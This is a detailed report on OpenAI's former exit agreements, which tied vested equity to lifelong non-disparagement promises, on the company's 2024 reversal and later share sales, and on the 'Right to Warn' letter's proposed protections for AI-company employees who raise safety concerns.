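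The more cautious wording fits the evidence about Altman better. He signed the Aestas agreement three times on the same page, so he approved it and could have read it. That doesn't show that he read section 7.5(c), a short passage in a long and technical contract, or that he remembered it a year later. Even if he had studied the section closely, he would have learned only that departing employees could lose vested units, not that they had to promise silence to keep them. He would have needed to see the General Release to learn that, and Lightcap signed that document, not Altman.

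Whether Altman's signature contradicts his denial also depends on what he was denying. His post was about a provision in the "exit docs", and the Aestas agreement is not an exit document. If he meant only that he hadn't known what OpenAI was telling people who resigned, his signature doesn't contradict him, but his apology for the letters left out that he had signed an agreement giving the company the same power. If he meant that he had no idea OpenAI could cancel vested equity at all, which is how Vox understood him, then he had signed away his employees' security in their main asset without noticing. That is possible, but the same excuse would not have helped an employee, because OpenAI applied section 7.5(c) to its staff whether or not they had noticed it.

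Altman did not say he was unaware of the ban on criticism. Some critics argued from this that an executive who knew nearly everyone was signing must have known that something was making them sign, because OpenAI offered no severance pay and people do not normally promise lifelong silence for nothing. The argument has some force, but OpenAI was asking departing employees for such promises by 2017, before staff had any equity to lose, and Hilton thought some signers might never have noticed the clause. An executive could have assumed that people kept signing out of habit or goodwill.

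Altman's defenders also argued that a shrewd executive would never have approved terms this harsh, because they were bound to come out and embarrass him badly. But the terms had stayed secret for about five years, so anyone who approved them knowingly might reasonably have expected the secrecy clause to keep them secret.

Kwon and Lightcap are harder to excuse. Kwon signed a letter that plainly stated the condition on vested units. Lightcap signed the document that linked the units to the ban on criticism and gave his own office the power to approve a departing employee's disclosures. Companies often send out standard letters with a signature already in place, so neither man necessarily read every copy, but these were the documents that departing employees received.

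Kwon wrote his message after the first Vox report and before the second, so "~month ago" means roughly 17 to 22 April. Yet Lightcap's signature is on exit papers dated 29 April that still contained the old terms, at least a week after the team had supposedly caught the problem. In another account, OpenAI said it noticed the problem in February and began updating the documents in April. If so, it kept using the old terms for about two months or more after noticing the problem.

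Redrafting a contract takes time, but OpenAI could have stopped threatening people with the old one in the meantime. It could have told its HR staff to leave out the line about equity, or to give everyone the full 60 days. Lightcap may not have been part of the team that Kwon meant. But while ignorance might explain what OpenAI did between 2019 and early 2024, it cannot explain the papers of 29 April for the company as a whole.

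When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the Aestas agreement without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly. Kwon said in a statement that the company was sorry for the distress it had caused "great people who have worked hard for us" and was working to fix the problem. OpenAI did not respond when asked whether Altman's signature contradicted his public statements.

Senior executives signed each of the main documents, and the company kept using them after it had noticed the problem. That is enough to hold the executives responsible, and Altman and Kwon both accepted some responsibility. Showing that Altman lied would require other evidence, such as emails between OpenAI and the lawyers who drafted section 7.5(c), notes from a meeting where someone explained the section to him, or instructions about how HR should treat people who would not sign.

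### Markov's declaration and the Musk trial

In an April 2025 court filing, the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the non-disparagement agreements and how far he was involved in them, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). Markov concluded that Altman was probably lying about other important things too, including OpenAI's commitment to its charter, the document in which it promised to develop AGI for everyone's benefit. The filing was a three-page declaration attached to a brief that Markov and eleven other former employees asked the judge to consider in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, had sued the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission.

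According to Futurism, Markov based his accusation on Altman telling staff at a company-wide meeting during the controversy that he had known nothing about the clause, after which Vox published the documents with his signature. The Decoder quoted Markov as writing that "this course of events" had led him to his view of Altman. The only new fact in the declaration is that Altman made the denial to employees in person as well as on social media. The claim that he lied still depends on the April 2023 signature, which was already public. Markov did not describe a conversation or an email that would show what Altman knew when he signed.

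By then Markov worked at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, but he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI did not comment directly on what he had said about Altman. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to accept the brief, on the grounds that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions she had to decide at that stage, so she did not rule on whether Markov's account was true.

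The trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026 looked like an opportunity to do so, because Musk's lawyers made Altman's honesty a central theme. On 12 May their lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. "I think so", Altman answered, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Molo named four witnesses who he said had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them: Sutskever, the former chief technology officer Mira Murati, and the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Altman disagreed with them. He also would not concede that the board had dismissed him in 2023 for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. When Molo pressed him on whether he had misled people in business, he replied "I do not think so", according to DW.

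The Mendocino Voice's detailed account of the cross-examination does not mention the exit agreements, although they would have suited this line of questioning well. Molo could have put a signed document next to a public denial. He did draw a similar contrast on another subject, reminding Altman that he had told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, without disclosing an indirect interest through another company. Newspaper reports omit much of a weeks-long trial, so lawyers may have raised the agreements at another point or included them in the exhibits.

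The Mendocino Voice's report on two other witnesses doesn't mention the exit terms either, though both might have known about them. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee who had joined the 2025 brief, described OpenAI's shift from research towards commercial products and the closure of her team. She left at the end of 2024, months after the company had dropped the old terms. McCauley sat on the board from November 2018 to November 2023, which covers most of the time that the terms were in force. In her video deposition she spoke of a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty, and said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Her testimony gives people a reason to be more sceptical of his denials in general, but it can't show whether he had read a particular clause.

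The jury did not have to decide whether he was honest. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that jurors sided with OpenAI in less than two hours, after its lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late. Musk said he would appeal.

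## OpenAI's reversal and what it left in place

OpenAI reversed its policy over two days in May 2024. In a statement on May 22, the day of the second Vox report, it said it would never take away vested equity, even from people who had refused to sign the exit papers. It also said it was removing the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and releasing former employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Altman, Kwon and Lightcap, who had all signed documents behind the policy, answered employees' questions at the company's weekly meeting that day, Bloomberg reported.

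On 23 May OpenAI sent a notice to former employees and told current staff about the change. In wording reproduced by TechBullion, it acknowledged that people leaving "may have been informed" that they had to sign a general release to keep their vested units. OpenAI itself had told them this. The company promised not to cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed the release, and not to enforce any non-disparagement or non-solicitation clause in other documents the person had signed. A non-solicitation clause is a promise not to lure away a company's staff or business contacts.

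### Which former employees OpenAI released

Andrew Carr, who had left in 2021, published the whole notice on X with the comment "I guess that settles that", according to BW People's *OpenAI Ends Non-Disparagement Clause For Employees*. But *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* identified only five people who had publicly reported their release, out of the 500 or more who might have signed, and suggested that OpenAI had not written to everyone.

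One former employee, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, offered a simpler explanation for the silence. This person received an email that lifted only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses. The clause that kept the agreement secret still applied, so the person could not announce the release without revealing that the agreement existed. The person asked HR for permission to talk about it, and HR agreed. Others in the same position might have spoken without permission, or been too cautious to ask for it.

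In some of the emails, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which presumably included the secrecy clause. OpenAI told Beth Barnes, the former employee who went on to METR, only that it would release her from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation provisions.

Piper said in the discussion that she was confident OpenAI had released people widely. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the reversal later told her they had been released, and she saw no common trait that OpenAI could have used to single them out. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, except people with mutual agreements. Those who had signed before 2019 did not reliably receive it, but in every case she knew of, OpenAI released them when they wrote to HR.

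If OpenAI had secretly left half its former employees bound, there would be a one in 64 chance that six people chosen at random were all free. If it had left a fifth bound, the chance would be about one in four. Piper's sample of six therefore makes a sham release unlikely, but it can't rule out a modest number of exceptions. The post was mainly about possible exceptions among a few people in senior policy and safety-testing jobs, most of whom had said nothing. Piper replied that leaving them bound would have been hard to keep secret and would have gained OpenAI little, and that most people avoid making public statements if they can.

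The exception for mutual agreements was not secret, but it may have mattered more than any oversight in the mailing. Departing employees need some bargaining power to get a promise in return, so those with mutual agreements were probably senior. Piper said they included Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist who had voted to remove Altman, and probably the OpenAI leaders who had left to found Anthropic. OpenAI had an understandable reason for the exception, since releasing these people while staying bound itself would have left it unable to answer their criticism, but it could have offered to cancel both promises.

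OpenAI's later statements left out the exception for mutual agreements. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) quoted a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, as saying that the company had voided the provisions "for all current and former employees" in May. Either OpenAI had by then released the people with mutual agreements too, or "all" was an overstatement. If the exception still applied, someone like Sutskever would be barred for life from criticising the company.

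### Whether the notice was binding

Barnes doubted the legal status of her own release because OpenAI had sent it by email, and under the General Release only a document signed by both sides could change the terms. Other critics added that the new promise lacked consideration, since former employees had given nothing in return for it. The wording also mattered, because a company that writes "we are releasing you" gives up a right, while one that "does not intend to enforce" an agreement is describing a plan it could later change.

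If OpenAI had sued a former employee despite its promise, the employee would have had good defenses. American courts can hold a company to a promise that someone has reasonably relied on, even if that person gave nothing in return. OpenAI had made its promise in writing to former staff and repeated it to the press. Barnes had also received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. She thought it would be "totally against OpenAI's interests" to sue someone over reasonable criticism about safety.

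The notice therefore probably protected most people well enough in practice. But relying on it carried some legal risk, which OpenAI could have removed with a short amendment for each person to countersign. The company had produced individual contracts, and demanded signatures within seven days, when it wanted people to give up their rights.

### Cancellation and Kokotajlo's units

OpenAI's promise dealt most directly with cancellation. Even here, a promise alone wasn't quite enough, because section 7.5(c) of the Aestas agreement made cancellation automatic. To keep its promise reliably, OpenAI had to change the agreement or accept that it had waived the rule.

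On 1 August 2024, the day Senator Chuck Grassley sent OpenAI a letter about its employee agreements, Altman wrote on X that the company had in May voided the provisions that let it cancel vested equity, and that it had never used them, Press Herald reported. This went further than OpenAI's May notice, which promised not to cancel units but did not mention removing the power to do so. OpenAI also said it had updated its documents. It probably did not need each employee's signature to change the Aestas agreement, since Aestas's managing company had signed the 2023 version on members' behalf. That made the change easier, but it also meant that employees might have little say if OpenAI wanted to change the terms again.

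It was less clear whether the reversal ended a second power to cancel units. Section 7.5(d) covered people whom the company removed, and it did not depend on a release. Taken literally, OpenAI's promise not to cancel "any vested units" covered this power too. But OpenAI made the promise in a notice about general releases, and the people most exposed to section 7.5(d) were current employees. Only the text of the revised agreement could show whether the power was gone.

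Daniel Kokotajlo was the obvious test of the promise. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Exodus*, written before the reversal, described him as having given up his equity to avoid signing, and he had certainly accepted that he would lose it. But he resigned in mid-April, so his 60 days to deliver a release had not run out when OpenAI sent its notice on 23 May. The notice expressly covered people who had not signed. If OpenAI kept its word, he kept both his vested units and his freedom to criticise the company. This is an inference from the dates and terms, not from a record of what he held afterwards or whether he later sold it.

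His case also shows how much the timing mattered. Someone who had refused to sign in 2022 would have passed the deadline long before the notice. OpenAI's statement that it had never cancelled any vested units implies that this person still owned theirs too, despite the automatic rule, but might have spent two years believing the units were gone.

### Forced sales and confidentiality

In the notice, OpenAI did not mention section 7.8(g), which gave it the power to buy out a former employee at any time. A forced sale is not a cancellation, because the company pays for the equity. OpenAI could therefore have bought out a critic in June 2024 and still truthfully said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. There is no sign that it did, but critics noticed the omission at once.

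OpenAI's reversal left some confidentiality duties in place. Former employees whose emails released them from the whole General Release no longer had to keep it secret, but it was unclear whether those released only from particular clauses still did. The confidentiality agreement that employees had signed when they joined stayed in force for everyone, so someone free to disparage OpenAI could now write that its safety testing was inadequate, but could not support the claim with an unpublished test result.

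The notice also didn't make clear whether people got back the legal claims they had signed away. If OpenAI would not enforce "the Agreement", it might also not enforce the release of claims, which was the agreement's original purpose. People in Barnes's position could not argue this, because OpenAI had lifted only two clauses for them and left the release in place.

### Tender offers and the letters from Congress

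The most important power that the notice did not mention was OpenAI's control over share sales, which the company had already used to threaten a man who would not sign. OpenAI had first told Vox that former employees could historically sell at the same price wherever they worked, but this did not address people who refused to sign.

OpenAI improved on that answer in a later email to CNBC, which TechBullion quoted. A spokesperson said that "all eligible current and former employees" had been offered the chance to sell at the same price, regardless of where they worked "or what they signed at departure", and that the company did not expect this to change. This covered people who had refused to sign, but OpenAI decided who was eligible, and an equal price did not guarantee that everyone could sell the same amount. According to CNBC reporting cited by Goldman, OpenAI told employees in June that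 it had changed its policy so that current and former staff could take part equally in its annual tender offers. The change implies that they had not been treated equally before.

Five senators wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024: Brian Schatz of Hawaii, three other Democrats and the independent Angus King. Most of the twelve questions in the U.S. Senate's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024) were about safety testing, security and computing power, but two dealt with the exit terms. The senators asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also asked whether it would remove any other provisions it could use to penalise people who raised concerns publicly, such as the ability to stop employees selling their equity in tender offers. If not, they wanted to know why, and what would prevent the company from using such provisions to discourage whistleblowers.

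Kwon replied on 31 July. He wrote that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement provisions, told people so in May, and sent a second communication and updated documents in July. He also wrote that OpenAI had "never canceled a current or former employee's vested equity" and would not do so, whatever agreements people had or had not signed. He did not say whether the company would give up its power to exclude people from tender offers.

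The omission is puzzling, because Kwon could have described the policy of equal participation that OpenAI had announced to its staff the month before. Perhaps he or the company's lawyers reused a sentence they knew to be safe. OpenAI may also not have wanted to promise senators that it would never exclude anyone, since a private company may have ordinary reasons to limit a sale, such as a buyer who wants only a certain number of shares. But the senators had asked about exactly that power and invited OpenAI to explain why it needed to keep it. A former employee who read the reply would have learned that her units were safe, but not whether she could sell them if she criticised the company.

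Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan took up the matter in a letter on 8 August (U.S. Senate, 2024). They asked for the evidence behind Kwon's assurances: copies of the May and July communications, copies of the updated documents, and an account of anything else OpenAI had done to inform people. They did not repeat the question about tender offers. They also asked which document would prevail if the employee handbook, which now contained OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, conflicted with an employment, severance or non-disclosure agreement.

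Warren and Trahan asked for the right documents and set a deadline of 22 August. Carr had already made the May notice public, but the revised contracts would show whether OpenAI had deleted only its power to cancel units, or also its powers to force a sale and to choose who could sell. If OpenAI handed the documents over, neither side seems to have published them.

### Share sales and the 2025 recapitalisation

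SoftBank's December 2024 offer was an early test of the new policy on equity sales. OpenAI had loosened its rules, and Goldman noted that even Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left to found Anthropic, seemed to qualify. But former employees still could not participate equally, because they were guaranteed only $2 million of the $10 million maximum.

A former employee who wanted to sell $10 million of equity in that offer, but could sell only the guaranteed minimum of $2 million, would have kept the other $8 million until the next sale, in October 2025. OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion to about $500 billion in between, so if her equity had risen in proportion, it would have been worth about $25 million. But she could not have known in December 2024 that waiting would be so profitable, and for those ten months most of her wealth would still have depended on a company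 that decided when she could sell.

Later sales were larger. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported the plans for the October sale. According to Allocations' *OpenAI tender offer explained*, more than 600 current and former employees ultimately sold $6.6 billion in shares, an average of at most $11 million each. In 2026 OpenAI bought the shares itself, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

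| Sale | Buyer | Amount | Valuation of OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | SoftBank | Up to $1.6 billion | $157 billion | Up to $10 million each; former staff assured of $2 million |
| October 2025 | Thrive Capital, SoftBank, T. Rowe Price and others | About $6.6 billion | About $500 billion | Up to $30 million each |
| 2026 | OpenAI | About $7 billion | $852 billion | Open to current and former staff |

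Former employees took part in all three, which makes it less likely that OpenAI was using the sales to punish people simply for leaving. The totals can't show whether OpenAI excluded any particular critic.

Between the second and third of these sales, in its recapitalisation of 28 October 2025, the company replaced the units with what Transformer called "regular equity". OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* explains that the recapitalisation turned the for-profit business into a new corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI, current and former employees and outside investors together held 47 percent of the new corporation, and Microsoft held roughly 27 percent.

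This mattered for the old terms because sections 7.5, 7.8 and 7.9 governed interests in Aestas, a limited liability company, and would not automatically apply to stock in a new corporation. To keep similar powers, OpenAI would have had to write them into the documents that govern the stock. It could have done so, since private companies often restrict the sale of ordinary shares or reserve a right to buy them back. The change of name from "unit" to "stock" therefore doesn't determine what a former employee can do with her holding.

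The California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object to the recapitalisation based on a long list of commitments from OpenAI. They cover the nonprofit's power to appoint directors, the safety committee's authority to halt a release, and 21 days' notice before certain major changes. None concerns employees' equity, their right to sell it, or the agreements they sign when they leave.

OpenAI's conduct since then suggests that it kept control over equity transfers, because holders who wanted to donate equity had to wait for the company to open a window. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that it opened one in November 2025, weeks after the recapitalisation. The previous rounds had been in 2021 and 2022, and the long wait had frustrated current and former employees who wanted to donate. A source also recalled the old fear that people might lose vested equity by breaking a non-disparagement promise.

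A stock market listing would weaken that control far more than the recapitalisation did, because former employees could sell to the public, usually after waiting some months. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but had not decided when it would happen (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By 1 December the listing was expected in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). Until the listing, former employees still depend largely on OpenAI to arrange or approve a sale.

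## The Right to Warn letter of June 2024

OpenAI's notice of 23 May 2024 dealt only with its own exit terms and left its confidentiality agreements in force. On 4 June, the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) asked all the leading AI companies to let current and former employees speak about dangers from AI without fear of punishment. The letter gives a few paragraphs of argument, then four principles for companies to adopt.

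### Who signed and why

The group formed around Daniel Kokotajlo. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, his statement on LessWrong that he had refused OpenAI's exit papers started the conversations that brought the others together. After the first Vox report, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, offered to represent him for free. Kokotajlo accepted and recommended Lessig to people who felt as he did. A week after the letter came out, Gazetteer SF reported that Lessig had 15 former OpenAI employees as clients, more than twice the number of former employees who had signed it.

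| Employer in June 2024 | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | None | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Ziegler | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | Neel Nanda | None |
| Google DeepMind, former | Ramana Kumar | None |

Kokotajlo said that the four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names because they feared retaliation, according to a New York Times article by Kevin Roose, reprinted in the NZ Herald. Four people were equivalent to about 0.5% of the roughly 770 employees OpenAI had in November 2023, but nobody knows how many others agreed with the letter and were too cautious to sign even anonymously. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the former heads of the Superalignment team, did not sign.

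The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Bengio and Hinton had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and Russell co-wrote a standard textbook on AI.

The signatories had different reasons. Kokotajlo was the most alarmed about the future. He told Roose that he saw a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2027 and a 70 percent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. In 2023 he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and he said Altman had seemed to agree but little changed. He valued the vested equity he had risked at about $1.7 million. (Lessig mentioned in an opinion piece for CNN that Kokotajlo had since got the equity back.)

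Wainwright, who had left OpenAI the week before, said he had lost much of his faith in the company's structure over the previous six months because he doubted that the nonprofit board could control the business or that the business would put the mission ahead of profit. Hilton was concerned that the public had no way to check whether AI companies kept their voluntary promises. He thought OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its plan for testing models for dangerous abilities, was well drafted. But he worried that the teams carrying it out might not get enough time, and that an employee who saw the company break its commitments could report it only to the company itself.

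Nanda wrote that he had nothing he wanted to warn about at Google DeepMind or at Anthropic, his former employer. He signed partly to make clear that the letter was not only about OpenAI.

### The argument

In outline, the signatories argued as follows:

1. Advanced AI carries serious risks, from deeper inequality and misinformation to loss of control over AI systems and even human extinction.
2. Scientists, policymakers and the public could help reduce these risks, but AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and unusual corporate structures are not enough to change that.
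3. The companies know much that outsiders don't about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely different harms are.
4. They have only weak duties to share some of this with governments and no duty to share it with the public. Not all of them will volunteer it.
5. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account.
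6. Confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising their concerns with anyone but the companies themselves.
7. Whistleblower law does not solve this, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many AI risks are not yet regulated.
8. Companies should therefore commit to principles that let employees give warnings safely.

The remark about corporate structures applied most obviously to OpenAI, with its nonprofit board.

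Statutes that protect reports of lawbreaking do not cover warnings about risky but legal conduct. Suppose a company plans four weeks of safety tests for a new model and stops after one. If it tells investors that it ran all four, an engineer who knows otherwise may have a fraud to report. If it says nothing about the tests, it has probably broken no law, and such a statute would not protect her. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) makes a similar point about Kokotajlo, arguing that OpenAI backed down because of press coverage and that the law offered him little protection.

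Companies that can't be trusted to volunteer information might also break a promise not to punish people who reveal it, but that promise would at least be easier to check. A company can skip a test without outsiders finding out, but an employee it fires for giving a warning knows what happened and can complain in public. Saunders wrote in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that employees and the public should be able to tell whether a company was broadly respecting the principles. Subtler retaliation, such as a missed promotion or a cancelled collaboration, would be much harder to prove.

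Saunders also didn't expect promises to be enough. He described the principles as a direction for both company policies and laws, and Kokotajlo called for regulation too. According to LawAI, the controversy over OpenAI's exit papers helped convince some lawmakers that AI employees needed new legal protection.

### What the four principles would require

Saunders explained each principle by the kind of information it covers. He defined confidential information as anything non-public about a company, including internal discussions. Trade secrets and other intellectual property are the part of this information that a competitor could use to copy the company's systems.

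| Principle | What an employee could reveal | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No ban on risk-related criticism | Public information and personal opinions | Anyone |
| 2. A verifiably anonymous channel | Confidential information related to the concern | The board, regulators and an independent expert organisation |
| 3. A culture of open criticism | Confidential information related to the concern, except trade secrets | The same bodies and the public |
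| 4. No retaliation for going public when other processes fail | Any confidential information related to the concern, but no more than necessary | The public |

Under the letter's first principle, a company would neither make nor enforce an agreement that forbids risk-related criticism, and would not respond to such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". Hindering is broader than cancelling and would include shutting a critic out of a tender offer. Saunders complained that OpenAI had still not said whether it would do this. The principle also has no exception for mutual non-disparagement agreements, which OpenAI had left in force in May.

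In another way, the principle offered less protection than OpenAI had just conceded, because it covers only criticism about risk. It might not cover a former employee who accused Altman of misleading the board about his investments, since that accusation could be about honesty rather than the dangers of any AI system. Saunders quoted the principle without the words "risk-related", perhaps from an earlier draft, and in that form it would protect any criticism of the company.

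The second principle calls for a "verifiably" anonymous channel for concerns that an employee can't explain without confidential information. "Verifiably" presumably means that employees can check that the company has no way to identify them. A web form behind a company login would fail that test, while one that an outside body ran, and that staff could reach from their own phones, would come closer. Even then, the details of a report might identify its author if, for example, only three people had been at the meeting it described.

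In Saunders's example of a good channel, a report goes simultaneously to every board member, to a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission if the matter concerns it, and to a technical expert at a government body without regulatory powers. His bad example is a phone line to a single director, who can tell which employee is calling and may keep an embarrassing report quiet. OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline, but even an anonymous hotline would not meet the principle if it reached only the company.

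**Open criticism.** The third principle covers confidential information that would be of little use to a competitor. Saunders imagined a company whose staff openly say among themselves that it doesn't care whether its AI systems make fair decisions. An employee who repeated this outside would reveal nothing about how the technology works, but would probably breach her confidentiality agreement. He also wanted companies to do more than tolerate such disclosures. A company might invite staff to write publicly every month about how work on its safety systems was going, including the failures. It would violate the principle if it then quietly reprimanded those who wrote anything negative, though an employee who used the invitation to complain about her manager would be misusing it.

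### When an employee could go public

The fourth principle depends on whether a company has an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. If it does, employees should use that process first, and the company must not retaliate if they go public after it fails. Without such a process, employees remain free to go straight to the public. In either case, they should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

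Suppose an engineer learns on 1 June that her company has cut a test of its new model from four weeks to one, and that the model failed part of it. The test checks whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company plans to release the model on 1 August, and its only reporting channel is a hotline to its own lawyers.

Since the hotline is not an adequate channel, she can go to a newspaper at once, and the company should not fire her, sue her or hold back her equity. She could reveal that the company cut the test short and that the model failed. She should still leave out details the public does not need, such as the questions that produced dangerous answers and the methods the company used to train the model.

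Now suppose the company has a channel like the one Saunders described, and promises to explain within 30 days how it will deal with each concern. The engineer must use the channel first. If the board replies on 20 June that it will finish the test before the release, she has no reason to go public. If she has no answer by the end of 1 July, she can speak to a reporter, as an employee does in Saunders's example.

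It is less clear what she may do if the board replies on 20 June that it has investigated and thinks one week of testing was enough, because the letter does not define failure. If only silence counts as failure, a company can prevent every disclosure by answering each report and changing nothing, but if an unsatisfactory answer also counts, any employee who disagrees with the company may go public. Saunders hoped the independent organisation would have the standing to announce, without giving details, that it had received several concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on some issue. Its support would be better evidence that the process had failed than the engineer's opinion.

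Timing is another difficulty, because the letter contains no exception for emergencies. If the release were on 10 June, the 30 days would end three weeks after it.

The letter also leaves unclear how the third and fourth principles fit together. The third alone would let the engineer tell a newspaper about the shortened test immediately, because the information is not a trade secret, but under the fourth she should go through an adequate channel first. Saunders's scheme suggests that the fourth principle matters mainly for trade secrets, since the third already covers everything else. A company could just as easily read the fourth as a waiting period for all confidential information.

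The condition gives companies a reason to build a good channel, because once they have one, employees lose the freedom to go straight to the press. Saunders and Ziegler both explained the letter as an attempt to get companies to create a procedure that people would use. Saunders wrote that if the procedure was fair and responsive, nobody should ever need to fall back on the press.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

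The signatories wrote that some of them feared retaliation because of past cases in the industry, but named none. Platformer recalled Google's firing of Timnit Gebru, a researcher on its AI ethics team. A more recent case was OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, in April 2024. The Information, which broke the news, reported that OpenAI had accused him of leaking but that it was unclear what he had leaked.

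Aschenbrenner gave his own account in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the day the letter came out. He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or its most important technical secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and senior managers, most of whom called it helpful. After a major security incident some weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. The board pressed the company's leaders about security, and the leaders were unhappy with him. He said HR gave him a formal warning, and someone there told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage.

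The following spring, Aschenbrenner said, a company lawyer asked him about his opinions on AGI and government involvement, what he had done during the November board crisis, and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter supporting Altman. OpenAI then searched his files and messages and found a document of safety and security ideas that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment.

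He said that sharing such documents was normal at OpenAI and that he had removed the sensitive parts. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was hardly secret, since OpenAI had publicly given its Superalignment project a four-year horizon. OpenAI also accused him of being unhelpful during the investigation, because he had not remembered who he sent the document to, and of discussing policy with outsiders in ways it disliked. He said the company told him he was being fired rather than warned "because of the security memo".

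A month later, OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). She did not address the HR warning or the words he attributed to the company.

Some of the dates in his story are also hard to reconcile. The Star reported that the incident he alluded to was a breach in early 2023, in which a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, and that he sent the board his memo afterwards. But he told Patel that OpenAI fired him just before his vesting cliff, which normally comes after one year, so he probably joined in about spring 2023. He is therefore unlikely to have written an internal memo some weeks before that breach. He may have meant a different incident or misremembered the order.

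It therefore remains Aschenbrenner's word against OpenAI's whether the company fired him for going to the board. Both agree that he raised security concerns and that OpenAI later dismissed him. Those facts alone may have discouraged colleagues who were considering raising their own concerns. Aschenbrenner said he had discussed the dismissal with a few dozen former colleagues, so some of the signatories may have heard his version before the public did.

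An anonymous channel might not have protected him, because managers had already seen the memo and would have guessed who sent it to the board. The dispute over the planning date is more relevant to the letter because it shows how much depends on who decides what is confidential. In this case OpenAI decided, after it had begun investigating him.

Unlike Kokotajlo's equity, his was entirely unvested. OpenAI offered him close to $1 million of it if he signed the exit papers, and he refused. He acknowledged that such an offer might be different from making people sign to keep vested equity. On the day of the interview, he published a long essay series on the future of AI, which became the basis for a hedge fund, as Fortune (2025) recounted. Few employees deciding whether to speak could count on similar success afterwards.

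### Leaks and trust inside the companies

Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokeswoman, told The New York Times that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She added that employees already had ways to express concerns, including the anonymous hotline. She did not say whether OpenAI would adopt any of the four principles. Google declined to comment.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected more bluntly. He agreed that whistleblower protections were necessary and that public discussion of the risks was important, but he thought disclosing confidential information could be dangerous however good the motive. In his view, the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary.

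He also worried that it would damage relations at work. Staff at AI companies had long talked openly about the chance that AI would kill everyone, he wrote, and company leaders had supported them in this as long as they did not share confidential information. If safety researchers reserved the right to break confidentiality, he argued, product teams would stop including them in meetings and sensitive discussions. Safety staff would then learn about problems later, when they were harder to fix.

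Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that in her experience product teams had asked for her opinion on ethical concerns before launches, knowing that she might delay or stop one, because they didn't want to launch with a serious problem and trusted her to be reasonable. Her reply covers objections raised internally, but not Achiam's worry that someone might later describe the meeting to a newspaper.

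The signatories asked for less than "carte blanche." The information must relate to a risk, employees should not reveal more than necessary, and they must first try an adequate channel if one exists. But a company that adopted the letter without such a channel would immediately have been close to the situation Achiam described, with each employee deciding alone what the public needed to know. It could have avoided this by setting up the channel first.

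Achiam thought it would have been enough to make a narrower request, for freedom to discuss risk without revealing confidential material. That is roughly the letter's first principle, and it would leave confidentiality agreements as restrictive as before.

### Secrets, harms and the employee's judgement

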